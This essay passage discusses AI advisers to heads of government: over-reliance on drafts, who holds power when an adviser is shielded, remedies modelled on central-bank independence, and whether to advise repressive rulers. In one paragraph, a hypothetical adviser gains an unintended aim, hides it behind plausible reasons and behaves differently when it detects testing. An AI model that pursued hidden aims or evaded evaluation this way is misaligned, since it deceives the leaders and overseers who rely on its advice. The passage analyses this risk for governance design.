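In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. A leader with 40 drafts to sign is in much the same position. People do seem to care whether an AI advises or acts, since participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) were more likely to refuse an AI's help when it would act for them than when it would only advise them on the same task. But a ready-made draft blurs that difference, because the leader who signs it appears to have made the decision.

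No heads of government took part in these experiments. The reply probably holds for a leader who forms a view before reading the advice and has time to question it, but it is much weaker for one who approves drafts all day.

### Who would hold the power

The developer, the officials who run the adviser, or the model itself could end up with the power that the leader loses.

A developer can influence every government that uses its model by slanting the weights. Using models from several companies gives a cabinet some protection.

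The officials who run the adviser choose its sources, write its instructions and decide when to update it. Protecting the adviser from the leader gives these officials more power because the leader can't interfere with their work. Fixed terms, published instructions and outside audits would limit what they could do unnoticed.

The model would hold power of its own if training had given it an aim that nobody intended. Suppose a developer rewards an adviser for accurate harvest forecasts. It might learn to recommend policies that make harvests easier to predict, such as fixed planting quotas, even when farmers would grow more without them. It could give plausible reasons for each recommendation. Comparing the model with a sealed copy would not reveal the aim, because the copy would have it too. Testing might also miss it, since a capable model might behave differently if it could tell that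 it was being tested. There is no public evidence that any cabinet's adviser has such an aim, but if one did, a rule against changing the model would make the problem harder to fix.

A leader who wants to control the adviser could accuse it of any of these faults, and sometimes the accusation would be true.

### When protection preserves a mistake

Suppose the adviser learned to forecast harvests when the rains came in April, but the rains now come in May. Every spring it wrongly predicts a failed harvest. The leader asks the board that guards the configuration to correct the model. The request looks to the board just like an attempt to suppress bad news.

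If 70 of every 100 such requests are attempts to hide something and 30 are honest corrections, a board that refuses them all leaves 30 errors uncorrected. If it instead tests each change against past harvests and judges 80 per cent of requests correctly, it lets through 14 bad changes and blocks 6 good ones. That is 20 mistakes instead of 30, but 14 of them are bad changes that the board has approved.

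Protecting an adviser can also preserve its way of thinking. Morris objects that independent central banks entrench one generation's economic ideas, "as if economic innovation ended in the 1990s". An AI adviser trained mostly on the economics of its time could do the same, and ministers might mistake its assumptions for facts.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to give the adviser no power to decide and make the leader do some of the thinking. On important matters, the leader could record a provisional view before seeing the recommendation, and keep it from the adviser, which might otherwise tell him what he wants to hear. Niu proposes mandatory delays before approval and a record of each document the system found but left out, with the reason. That record would have shown the leader the report on the port strike. These steps take time, which is scarce in a crisis, and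 the record of omitted documents is useful only if somebody reads it.

A second remedy is an open override. If Australia's treasurer and central bank can't agree on monetary policy, the government may impose its own policy. It must accept responsibility for that policy, and the treasurer must give Parliament the order, the government's reasons and the bank's statement. A leader who wanted to correct an AI adviser could follow the same procedure, with the office that runs the adviser supplying the opposing statement.

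No Australian government has used this power, and an attempt to abolish it in 2023 failed. Morris credits it with encouraging discussion, but ministers have also used it as a threat. Paul Keating says that as treasurer in the late 1980s, he threatened to use it to make the bank raise interest rates. A law for AI advisers should therefore require officials to log threats as well as formal orders.

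Putting an expiry date on the adviser's mandate would force elected politicians to reconsider its role. Morris cites the political theorist Leah Downey, who proposes regular reviews of central bank independence so that governments don't lose the habit of using their authority. An adviser's mandate might lapse after five years unless the legislature renewed it, but a leader with a majority could let it lapse just before an embarrassing forecast. The law could make this harder by setting the renewal vote well before an election and keeping the old mandate in force for another year if the vote failed.

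Rival advisers let the leader bypass any one of them, as the sealed reports did for Qing emperors. But he can pick whichever answer he likes, and the advisers may exaggerate to offset one another. Suppose the true harvest loss is 30 per cent, a rival reports 10, and the leader averages the reports he receives. An adviser trying to make him believe 30 must then report 50, and if he ignores the rival, he will believe 50. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting game designed to test this kind of counteracting advice.

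The adviser's errors still need correcting, and if the leader can't be trusted to do it, an outside body must. This body would control the adviser, even with split keys and published tests. It should be able to repair faults and restore earlier versions but not choose the adviser's subjects or goals, and its members should serve limited terms. Even with these limits, the body would have some political power, because a repair can change what the adviser recommends.

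### Should anyone advise a repressive ruler well?

Insulation could also succeed and leave a brutal ruler with excellent advice. One argument is that this would still be good, because the people he rules suffer most from his mistakes, as they did in the famine under Mao. A ruler who learns early that the wheat harvest has failed can buy grain, and one who knows how strong his neighbour's army is may decide not to attack it. If honest advisers refuse to serve him, flatterers will take their place. His fall might bring a civil war or a worse ruler.

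The opposite answer is that good advice helps the leader stay in power and repress people more efficiently. With an accurate forecast of unrest, he knows which towns to send troops to. Even a harvest forecast can help him feed loyal districts and let the others starve. On this view, those who supply the adviser share responsibility for how he uses it, even if its advice also does good.

Whether a supplier should give advice to a murderous ruler can depend heavily on the subject. Suppose that five more years of his rule would lead to 20,000 more deaths than a successor's rule would. An honest harvest forecast saves 10,000 people from famine but raises his chance of staying in power for those five years from 70 to 75 per cent, which adds 1,000 deaths on average. A forecast of protests saves nobody and raises his chance from 70 to 90 per cent, which adds 4,000 deaths on average. On these figures,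 a supplier should provide the first forecast and refuse the second. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to help a murderous ruler would refuse both.

Nobody will have such exact figures, but a developer or foreign host could still offer forecasts of harvests, epidemics and floods while withholding forecasts of dissent. The ruler might get those from another model, and he could misuse the harvest forecast too. Publishing that forecast would at least let farmers, aid agencies and neighbouring countries prepare for a shortage, whatever he did.
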